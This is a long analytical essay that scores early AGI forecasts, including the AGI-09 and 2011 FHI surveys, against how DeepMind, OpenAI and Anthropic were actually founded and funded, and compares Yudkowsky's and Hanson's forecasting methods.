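Ben Goertzel, the risk researcher Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 of the participants for *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Eight worked for independent AI groups, technology organisations or large corporations, and the other two were a nonprofit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research.

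The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing for a human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. They then estimated the dates again, assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year. This was a huge sum for a field where Goertzel had recently offered recruits shares instead of salaries.

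Most participants did not expect massive funding to make much difference. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median participant gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 with ordinary funding, and that extra funding moved the dates by only a few years. Many said that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from "just a few dedicated, capable researchers", which is close to Yudkowsky's view that a few insights were missing. Several thought that massive funding would slow the work because scholars would turn to making money and administration. One feared that it would corrupt the field and suppress dissent. Another argued that people build each generation of tools with the previous one, which takes time however much anyone spends.

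Several also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. They pointed out that well-funded efforts built around one idea had failed before, including Japan's Fifth Generation project, and preferred modest funding for many groups with different approaches.

Goertzel and colleagues argued that these doubts were probably sincere, because the people who expressed them would have gained most from the money. That is reasonable, but those people could still have been wrong, and a researcher who thinks that progress depends on a few capable people may well expect to be one of them. Some copies of the questionnaire also mistakenly said $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the results combine answers to two different questions.

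Investors have since provided the money. Quartz (2026), citing Stanford HAI's latest report, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, though this covers much more than research on AGI. This investment does not settle whether the specialists were wrong about money, because they were asked what it would do for the field as it stood in 2009. Their answers about method suggest that they would have spent it badly. The questionnaire listed neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base, among other approaches. A strong majority preferred "integrative" designs that combined many of them, as Goertzel's own Novamente did, so if these 21 people had handed out $100 billion, they would probably have given a small part of it to large neural networks.

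*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the poll, reported that the specialists were especially sceptical of concentrating funding on a few approaches. They had good reason, since nobody in 2009 could show which approach deserved the money. But the companies that lead in 2026 put most of their money into one family of neural networks. By this report's grades, those who thought a few capable researchers could do without great resources were wrong.

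One participant did foresee that AI might become useful before it had a mind. This participant wrote that a program could pass a third-grade exam "by advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a child. Language models passed such exams well before the median date of 2030, and companies could already sell the models when they did.

### Which builder would be most dangerous

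Goertzel and colleagues also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four participants put the probability above 60% for all three builders. Only four gave the same figure for all three. The other 17 thought that the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

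The participants did not estimate how likely each builder was to come first, so their answers can't be scored on that point. Someone who thought a military AGI would be a disaster might also have thought it very unlikely.

### Six boxes on a form

The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, asked that question directly two years later, at a conference it held on 14–17 January 2011. The conference brought together philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, according to the institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*. Bostrom ran the poll with Anders Sandberg, who had set out the eight cases on the Extropians list in 2003. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%.

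The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents then estimated the probability that each type of organisation would develop it first: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open source project, or "other".

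*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported that industry, academia and the military received the most support, with no statistically significant difference among them. Small groups and open source projects generally received less. Suggestions under "other" included the finance industry, an accident in a narrow AI project, and something bacterial.

With so few forms, the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the three were level. Suppose the gap between a person's figures for industry and academia varied with a standard deviation of 30 points. The margin of error on the average gap would be about

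2 × 30 ÷ √35 ≈ 10 points,

so the respondents could have favoured industry by several points without the test detecting it. Sandberg and Bostrom showed the answers in a chart and gave no averages in the text.

One respondent noted that military and government AI draws on industry and academia. The report adds that breakthroughs there would presumably turn into state-controlled projects quickly if they looked strategically important, but it does not make clear whether the respondent or the authors drew that conclusion. This forecast of a government takeover also shows a weakness in the poll's question. If a company built the machine and the state seized it a month later, "industry" would be the right answer, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know who would control the machine.

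Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their respondents thought a large organisation was more likely to succeed than a smaller project. That forecast has done well so far. However, the only box on the form that mentioned size was the one for small groups, so the conclusion depends on counting academia as large. A university is large, but the team doing the work may be a professor and two students, as it was for AlexNet a year later.

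The respondents' hopes may have affected their forecasts. Those who gave open source a better chance also tended to think an extremely good outcome more likely, with a correlation of 0.64. They may have believed that open development is safer, or they may have been optimistic about both.

### How to score a probability

A respondent who put 40% on industry was neither right nor wrong in the ordinary sense, so grading the answer takes a formula. The usual one comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to judge forecasts of rain that forecasters could not improve by hedging. For a single question, the Brier score is

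B = Σ (fⱼ − oⱼ)²

where *fⱼ* is the probability given to option *j*, and *oⱼ* is 1 for the option that happens and 0 for every other. The best score is 0, and the worst is 2, for someone who was certain of the wrong answer.

Suppose that industry is the answer. A person who gave a third each to industry, academia and the military scores

(1/3 − 1)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 ≈ 0.67.

The table compares some other forecasts. All the inputs are illustrative, and none comes from an actual form.

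| Forecast | Score if industry is first |
|---|---|
| 60% industry, 20% academia, 20% military | 0.24 |
| A third each on industry, academia and military | 0.67 |
| An even split over all six boxes | 0.83 |
| 60% military, 20% industry, 20% academia | 1.04 |
| 90% small group, 10% industry | 1.62 |

Someone with no idea might have split the probability evenly over the six boxes, for a score of 0.83. Splitting it evenly over only the three large kinds of organisation improves the score to 0.67, which is roughly the improvement that came from the respondents' main insight. Favouring industry over the other two would have improved the score much more.

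The formula also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that industry has a probability *p* of being first, writes down *f*, and gives the rest to one alternative. The score the forecaster should expect is

2p(1 − f)² + 2(1 − p)f²

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. With a real belief of 60%, writing 60% gives an expected score of 0.48, and pretending to be certain gives 0.80.

Brier meant the score for long series of forecasts. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster scored an average of 0.19. Someone who said 30% every time would have done worse, scoring 0.42, so the forecaster knew something about the weather on particular occasions. The first AGI will arrive only once. A person who put 100% on industry by a lucky guess would get a perfect score, and nobody could tell from this question alone whether they had guessed or known. The score is also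 provisional, like the other grades.

One question on the form did have a clear answer within weeks. IBM's Watson computer was about to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its greatest human champions, and the respondents estimated its chances. The median was 64.5%, and Watson won. That median forecast scores

2 × (1 − 0.645)² ≈ 0.25,

compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The most confident respondent, at 90%, scores 0.02, and the least confident, at 30%, scores 0.98. One person thought that Watson had already won, having confused a training match with the real one. So the group was on the right side but cautious, about a narrow system that IBM was confident enough to put on television. This is weak evidence about its judgment of a machine decades away.

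### Who filled in the forms

People who attend an AGI conference and then answer questions about AGI are more likely than most to think it is coming. In a later poll by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, 65% of the people approached from AGI conferences replied, but only 10% of the members of a Greek AI association did, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticised the poll partly because the AGI group was also the largest, with 72 people, and typically expected human-level AI sooner than the others. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the Greek group's was 2050. But the median for a group of leading AI researchers was also 2040, so enthusiasm may not explain the whole difference.

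The effect of selection on the answers about who would build AGI is less clear. Academic conferences draw academics, who might overrate universities, and only two of the 21 people at AGI-09 worked for a major corporation. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, computer scientists, AI researchers and everyone else on who would be first. Their groups were so small, with six philosophers and eight AI and robotics researchers, that they could have detected only a very large difference.

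The 35 forms may have held fewer than 35 independent opinions, because some respondents came in groups whose members presumably held similar views. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), called the survey a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular". He also noticed that the people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in much the same way, a similarity that more forms from the same circle would not have corrected.

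Expertise in AI also helped less than one might expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI and that rewording a question can substantially change their answers. Predicting who would build it is harder still, because that depends on investors and governments as much as on algorithms.

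### Why academia looked like a good bet

The respondents' clearest mistake was rating universities about as highly as companies. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 87 notable AI models in 2025 and academia produced one.

In 2011, however, academia had the stronger record. Universities released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023). IEEE Spectrum (2023) reported that new AI PhDs in 2011 were going to industry and academia in nearly equal numbers. A careful forecaster who ignored theories about AGI and looked up who had built the best systems would have ranked academia first and been less accurate than the poll.

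To forecast better, the respondents would have needed to foresee that the cost would soon exceed what a university could pay. Academia continued to supply ideas and people, but Google hired AlexNet's three creators within months. Someone who expected a university to make the breakthrough was partly right about neural networks but wrong about who would build on it.

Universities also had a better chance if the way to AGI was to copy the brain. Of the 32 people who answered a question about this, eight expected the first human-level machine to be extremely close to biology, such as an emulation of a human brain, and another twelve expected the brain to inspire much of its design. Large academic projects did try to simulate brains. Two of them, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, both based in Lausanne, were still among the four largest AGI projects in 2020, alongside DeepMind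 and OpenAI (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020). Neither brain project has produced anything that competes with a language model.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute still listed OpenAI as a nonprofit in that survey, and found that many academic projects had funding from military agencies such as DARPA. The 2011 form had no option for a nonprofit that would need a company's money, or for a university team working for the Pentagon. A respondent who had foreseen OpenAI's history would have had to choose between "industry", "small independent group" and "other", and the score would have depended on that choice.

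## How the forecasters helped to create the leading labs

Like OpenAI, the other two leading developers of 2026, DeepMind and Anthropic, would have been hard to place on the 2011 form. All three began as small groups with a mission, and much larger companies later paid for most of their computing. Several of the founders had read, met or worked with the forecasters of the 2000s, so the forecasters influenced the outcome they were trying to predict.

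### Shane Legg and DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg had spent about ten years among people who wanted to build AGI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He was a former employee of Goertzel's and had suggested the term "AGI". His doctoral thesis, which proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. An old encyclopedia entry, also titled *Shane Legg*, puts the prize at $10,000.

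How Legg first became interested in AGI is less certain. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) cites an article for the claim that he discovered the idea through a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. That account is second-hand, and in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg himself traced his belief that AGI was coming to a Ray Kurzweil book he read in about 2001. Yudkowsky's talk was probably one influence among several.

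By 2009 Legg knew SIAI's plan and rejected it. In a blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that SIAI seemed to think AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could be safe. He thought that relying on a single project meant "almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several teams, dropping those that made no progress and adding new ones. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on safety once a team began to make serious progress.

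That October he gave a talk to about 50 people in London, which Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, summarised. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop and many research groups would be working on brain-like designs. The groups with promising results would get access to the supercomputers of the time, which would run at an exaflop (10^18 operations a second). Nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so an exaflop computer at full speed would have needed

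2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 230 days.

Legg was therefore roughly right about the size of the machine. He also correctly predicted that a small group would prove itself and then get to use somebody else's supercomputer. The particular neural networks he discussed soon went out of fashion, and the companies did not need the detailed understanding of the brain that he expected.

Legg's co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. Sebastian Mallaby, author of a history of DeepMind, told the writer Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis had met at a lecture on AI safety. They needed money, and Legg knew where to find people who took AGI seriously. In *Book Review*, millicosm retells Mallaby's account that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them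 both to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had been supporting SIAI since the winter of 2005–06, when he matched $100,000 in donations from others, according to Timelines.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history of the AI companies based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes Hassabis walking into a party at Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010 and seeing a chessboard. He had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, in DeepMind.

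We can be fairly sure that SIAI made this introduction, because Yudkowsky and Soares admit it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), listing it among the effects of their institute's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". It is harder to know how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis had been interested in Thiel as an investor long before the party and might have reached him some other way. But he later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard", and Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) reports that almost everyone else he asked said no. They had good reasons, since the company had no product or revenue. Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have started later or smaller.

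### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

Thiel's money was enough to start DeepMind but not to keep it independent. In late 2012, AlexNet's three creators, a professor and two graduate students, auctioned their services. Metz and colleagues recount that DeepMind made an offer but quickly dropped out, while Baidu, Microsoft and Google kept bidding. Google won at $44 million, about twenty times what Thiel had invested in DeepMind.

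Around the same time, Thiel decided against investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis disliked raising money and wanted to do science. By then DeepMind had a program that learned to play old Atari video games, and Larry Page saw a demonstration. Elon Musk, an early investor, tried to buy the company. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google, but Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to let an independent board oversee any AGI. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million.

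DeepMind brought Google a research team, a working demonstration and a goal that few of Google's managers took seriously, and Google supplied the computers. A rival estimated that DeepMind rented 5,000 graphics chips from another part of Google for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The reviewer of Mallaby's book thought that staying independent would have been hard for DeepMind but possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money to do so.

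### OpenAI's answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers. He also proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit, with startup-like pay for the staff, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

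Many accounts begin OpenAI's story with a quarrel at Musk's birthday party, where Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring people to digital life. Metz and colleagues date the party to July 2015, while Fortune (2023), following Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, puts it in 2013. Altman's email shows that he had proposed the project before July 2015, but the quarrel may have made Musk more willing to fund it.

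OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders first planned to raise $100 million, but they announced $1 billion in commitments. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI (2024). In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an email listed by The Tech Emails Files.

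That month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director and one of AlexNet's creators, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He wrote that top people produce such ideas, and that massive computer clusters help but "play a less important role". This view was close to Yudkowsky's. By June 2017, Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly.

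Sutskever explained what had changed in emails later published by OpenAI (2024) during its legal fight with Musk. In the past, a large cluster let a company run many experiments at once but couldn't make a single large experiment run much faster, so a university could compete with Google. Then researchers learned to join hundreds of chips together. They could now run an experiment 100 times as big as one machine could handle and still finish in about the same time, and the smallest competitive cluster grew 10- to 100-fold. In July, he asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million, and guessed that AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic spent nearly twice that on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

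OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it wanted to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company. But Sutskever wrote these passages years before the lawsuit, and they are good evidence of how a small, idealistic group discovered that it needed a great deal of money. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, expected OpenAI to be, in turn, three kinds of builder that the forecasters had treated as rivals: a nonprofit until the end of that year, a company with its own hardware from 2018, and then a "government project (when: ??)".

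Musk demanded control of the new company, did not get it, and left in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 the founders set up a company under the nonprofit and capped investors' profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and provided cloud computing to the partnership, to which OpenAI contributed its researchers and their language models.

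OpenAI's founding also ended Hassabis's hope that a single project would build AGI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had never belonged to the Singularity crowd but shared SIAI's view that this would be safest, and imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded research centre. Legg, who did belong to that crowd, had wanted several teams. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that in June 2026 Hassabis described AGI as arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

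### Anthropic's founders and their backers

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Metz and colleagues report that he thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial, and that he and others left after failing to persuade the board to remove Altman. Amodei has denied leaving because of the deal or commercialisation. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing against somebody else's. About 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic in 2021.

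Anthropic's link to the old forecasters is looser than DeepMind's and is mostly through donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, matched donations to SIAI in the winter of 2010–11. In May 2011 he began discussing SIAI's work with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Timelines records that Amodei was on the first phone call. Ten years later Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A round. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. He was then prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that had come to consider AI risk a priority. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion.

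### What this does to the scores

| Lab | What the founders brought | Early money | Large company's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | AGI research and a program that learned Atari games | £1.4 million from Thiel and his firm, 2010 | Google bought it for $650 million in 2014 and supplied computers |
| OpenAI | Leading researchers who wanted a rival to Google | About $135 million in donations | Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied computers |
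| Anthropic | About 15 people, including leaders of the GPT-3 work | $124 million, 2021 | Amazon and Google agreed to invest $6 billion in 2023 and supplied computers |

People who expected a small group with a mission to reach the front of the field were right about the founders, but wrong to think that such a group could stay small and cheap. Each lab needed a large company's money and computers within about four years of its founding, long before it had anything that could improve itself without much human help. OpenAI is the nearest thing to the charity that SIAI wanted to be, and it set up a company a little over three years after it was founded.

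The three labs also support the forecast less strongly than three independent successes would. Altman and Musk started OpenAI in response to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had not found an investor in 2010, the other two might not exist in anything like their present form.

A forecaster who helps to bring about what he predicted also deserves less credit for foreseeing it. Small groups of believers mattered partly because Yudkowsky introduced one of them to a rich man. The same applies to Page, who said in 2007 that Google was trying to build AI on a large scale and in 2014 bought the company most likely to do it. The forecasts of cost don't have this problem, because nobody at SIAI was trying to make AI need a $35 billion data centre. SIAI's mistake about resources is therefore better evidence of how well it reasoned than its correct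 forecast about founders is.

### Did SIAI start the race?

In his 2025 essay, Dai criticised SIAI's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself, which it still held in about 2013, by then under the name MIRI. He argued, among other things, that the plan was bound to draw other groups into the race, such as DeepMind and OpenAI. He also thought it made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention. He had already disagreed with SIAI in 2004, when he urged it to spend more on publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and to look into making people more intelligent first.

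Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that Dai was treating two independent decisions by Yudkowsky as one. The first was to try to build Friendly AI, and the second was to tell everyone loudly how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. He counted introducing Hassabis to Thiel as part of the second. Byrnes said he would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group whose work had no bearing on making AI more capable. Byrnes did think there was a strong case, at least at first sight, that the publicity had brought superintelligence closer, though it had also helped to create the field of AI safety. Dai himself had recommended publicizing the dangers in 2004. Byrnes described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy, and he was not around at the time.

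The OpenAI emails support Byrnes's account. Altman named Google as the rival, and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". SIAI's own attempts to build AGI gave others little reason to hurry. Goertzel recalled on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2010), that SIAI and his company paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in 2008. Eleven interns worked on it that summer, but SIAI soon lost interest.

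In a February 2023 post, which Smoking Robot reproduces, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, had "got many of us interested in AGI", and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic, so the claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else deserves little weight. The influence he describes is mostly publicity, which is again Byrnes's explanation.

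But Dai's claim could be true even if nobody feared SIAI, because the plan could have inspired people by giving them a justification to borrow. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky explained that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that SIAI had decided to do it. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders likewise believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, and Altman's email to Musk has the same logic. However, people can easily arrive at this argument by themselves, as physicists who feared a German atomic bomb did in 1939.

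Some of the race would have happened without the forecasters. Baidu, Microsoft and Google bid for AlexNet's creators because the program worked. In a LessWrong discussion, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one commenter thought that most advances had come from people who understood little of the arguments about doom, but that OpenAI had sped things up. Another expected market forces to produce AGI eventually, with or without warnings. Neither could say how many years sooner AGI would arrive because of the mission-driven labs, which matters more than who inspired whom.

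People who heard the warnings without the plan could help separate Dai's explanation from Byrnes's. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned at length about AI, but Bostrom had no plan to build it. Musk publicly recommended the book in August 2014, and Altman did so in February 2015. They founded OpenAI that December, which suggests that warnings alone can draw people into building AI. Legg's case is harder to interpret because in 2000 Yudkowsky was presenting the importance of AI together with his plan to build it, and did not yet think it would be dangerous by default.

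DeepMind's first pitch to investors would be better evidence. If the founders told Thiel that SIAI or a similar group might get there first, Dai is right about the first link in the chain. If they argued only that AGI had become possible and would be enormously valuable, Byrnes is probably right. Thiel's reasons for investing matter too. When he first gave money to SIAI, its stated mission was still to create a self-improving AI. If that plan persuaded him that a small team could do it, then it helped DeepMind get funding, even if Hassabis never considered it.

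## Which ways of reasoning did well

No forecaster was right on all five scoring points. In the table, "no grade" means the forecaster made no clear claim about that point.

| Forecast | Type of organisation | Serious contenders | Resources needed | Openness | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's first plan, January 2000 | Wrong | No grade | Partly right | Wrong | Right |
| SIAI's private team, from late 2000 | Wrong | Unresolved | Wrong | Partly right | Partly right |
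| Molloy and Poley's secret military AI, 2000 | Wrong | No grade | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Goertzel's Novamente, 2002 | Right | No grade | Wrong | Right | Partly right |
| Hibbard's rich organisations, 2003 | Partly right | No grade | Right | No grade | Partly right |
| Hanson's broad industry, 1998–2013 | Right | Partly right | No grade | Partly right | Partly right |
| The LessWrong reader's server farms, 2010 | Right | No grade | Right | Right | Partly right |
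| "Google has already won", about 2013 | Partly right | Wrong | Right | No grade | No grade |

SIAI's claim that one project would leave all the others behind is unresolved because it was about the takeoff, which has not happened. Hanson's grade on openness is a compromise because methods spread between developers, as he expected, but the leaders keep their weights secret. Sandberg has no row because he never said which of his eight cases was the real one.

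Nobody in the table predicted that a handful of close rivals would be building advanced AI. The forecasters differ most on resources. People who thought about computers and budgets did well there, while people who thought mainly about the design of a mind did badly.

The LessWrong reader of 2010 has the best row, but luck could explain it. Suppose someone picks at random between right, partly right and wrong on four points. The chance of getting at least three of them right is

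4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9.

If 30 people guess like this, the chance that at least one does so well is 1 − (8/9)³⁰, or about 97%, and far more than 30 people posted on the lists. A forecaster's reasons are therefore better evidence than the grades, since a lucky guesser is unlikely to have the right reasons too.

### Hanson's economics and Yudkowsky's theory of minds

According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson thought forecasters should use ideas that have already made successful predictions, because people can't tell a theory that explains the past from one they have unconsciously fitted to it. He took most of his ideas from economics.

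His most successful forecast was that AI designs would converge and improvements would spread between developers. It came true largely for the reasons he gave. People found out what worked, and then the popular approach attracted more users, tools and specialised chips, which made it harder to use anything else. In 2008 the AGI projects had almost nothing in common, so he could not have made this forecast by extrapolating from them.

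Hanson's worst forecast about who would build AI was that a broad industry would do it. He reasoned that standards and leaks would keep any one project from getting far ahead. But chipmaking also has standard methods and engineers who change jobs, and a single foundry in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips because a new factory costs so much. Economics covers both broad and concentrated industries, so Hanson's rule of using tested ideas gave him no way to determine whether AI would turn out more like software or more like chipmaking.

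Hanson made a different kind of mistake in trusting Cyc. He relied on Douglas Lenat's explanation of why Eurisko had stalled. That explanation had no record of successful predictions, so by his own rule Hanson should have trusted it less.

Yudkowsky reasoned from a theory of what minds are and how they work, and his criticism of Cyc was his clearest success. On page 228 of the debate volume, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc might still understand "four" but would know nothing about the real world, because the words had meant something only to the people who typed them in.

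Yudkowsky was right about Cyc for the reason he gave. But the same theory would have led few people to language models. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers and learns what to do with them from how people use them in text. In 2008 he scorned the idea that a program could get knowledge from English sentences, and few of his readers would have guessed that this approach would succeed.

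His big mistake was about hardware. He argued on page 613 that although human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, most of the difference between the two species is "almost certainly algorithmic". That may be true, but it doesn't follow that people could build a mind cheaply. Even if a human-level program needs fewer than 10 million lines of code, a lack of computing power could still hold its builders back.

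In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that many of the interesting recent results had come from people using huge amounts of compute. He attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to any basic fact about computer science. He may well be right about that too, but the people who were going to build AI already had those limitations in 2008. He used a theory about what an ideal designer could do with a desktop computer to forecast what actual programmers would do.

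### The bomb, the server farm and the decision tree

People who compared AI with the Manhattan Project were right about its scale. The bomb cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and Anthropic now spends at least that much on compute and infrastructure in a year. This looks like luck, because the bomb was expensive for a reason unrelated to AI, the enormous factories needed to separate uranium. Someone who had compared AI with the aeroplane, which two bicycle makers invented, would have expected a small project. The Manhattan Project comparison was wrong in suggesting that a government would build AI, because nobody could tell a government in advance what building it would take.

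The LessWrong reader of 2010 asked what AI would need that few people had, and answered fast machines, training data and money, which the big internet companies already had and were getting more of. The forecast came true for the reasons the reader gave, including trade secrets.

The later post that declared Google the winner shows how the same reasoning can fail. Its author assumed that whoever owned the scarce resource would win. But a new company can rent computers, and investors gave Anthropic the money to do it. The approach also depends on knowing what is scarce. Yudkowsky also looked for the scarce input, and he thought it was insight. Ilya Sutskever still thought so in early 2016, when he was already running OpenAI's research. A reader in 2010 had some evidence for a different answer, because companies were already making large sums from machine learning on large datasets.

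Sandberg's tree of eight cases works well given the right facts. Up to 2025, AI did not develop itself rapidly, reaching the frontier took enormous resources, and the effect on the world was large. This matches his fourth case, which requires a huge effort by a state or something as rich. If AI does start to develop itself rapidly in the big data centres, his eighth case applies, and a giant project is still the likely winner. A small team wins only if the threshold turns out to be low.

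Sandberg didn't predict who would build advanced AI, so he couldn't be wrong about that. No evidence has emerged for his guess that people who thought a seed AI would be easy to build were working on one in cellars. A scenario that assumes people will act on their stated beliefs can be wrong even when its logic is sound, because people often don't. His cases also left out investors, who turned out to matter more than governments or hobbyists.

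### The 2023 review of the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most careful comparison of the two men's records. It scored only claims from the published debate. Each claim in the table states Yudkowsky's position, though the reviewer doubted that he had made the last one.

| Claim | Who did better, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
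| AIs will not easily share what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right design | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Simple designs will be able to do many things | Depends on the reading |

The reviewer gave Hanson a modest lead. Depending on how much weight each topic gets, the result could range from a tie, for example if Cyc is considered very important, to a clear win for Hanson. The reviewer also said they had skimmed parts of the debate, and thought their most likely serious mistake was missing a statement rather than misjudging one.

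Forecasts can be hard to score, as in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson over how much AI would need human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, because the program played better without centuries of human expertise. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could make quick progress without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, needed human games to get started. GPT-4's developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written, and 18 people worked on the data for Google's PaLM 2, more than worked on its architecture.

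In 2023 the reviewer was unsure whether language models would matter more than programs like AlphaGo Zero, and said Hanson deserved a fraction of a point if they did. As of late 2026, language models are the leading systems, so Hanson earns that fraction of a point.

Readers disputed several of the reviewer's judgments. Some would have sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, because developers usually train a new language model from scratch and discard the old one. These readers thought one language model could learn from another only through distillation, which means training on the other model's answers. Others replied that averaging the parameters of two language models had worked in experiments, though a critic pointed out that the models needed a common starting point. Distillation has since become the important case, so the reviewer's judgment on sharing looks better now than it did in 2023.

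Another reader disputed the point about hardware, arguing that researchers given modern AI chips in 2008 would still have needed many years to invent methods that used them well, while researchers given the methods could have got a long way with the computers they had. The Transformer weakens this argument because its advantage over older designs grows with compute, so the paper describing it would have been much less useful in 2008 than it is today.

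The same reader made a better point, that money for chips is not enough to build the best models. If it were, the organizations with the most money would have them, including governments and companies outside the technology industry. No such government or company leads in 2026, so a developer evidently needs expertise as well.

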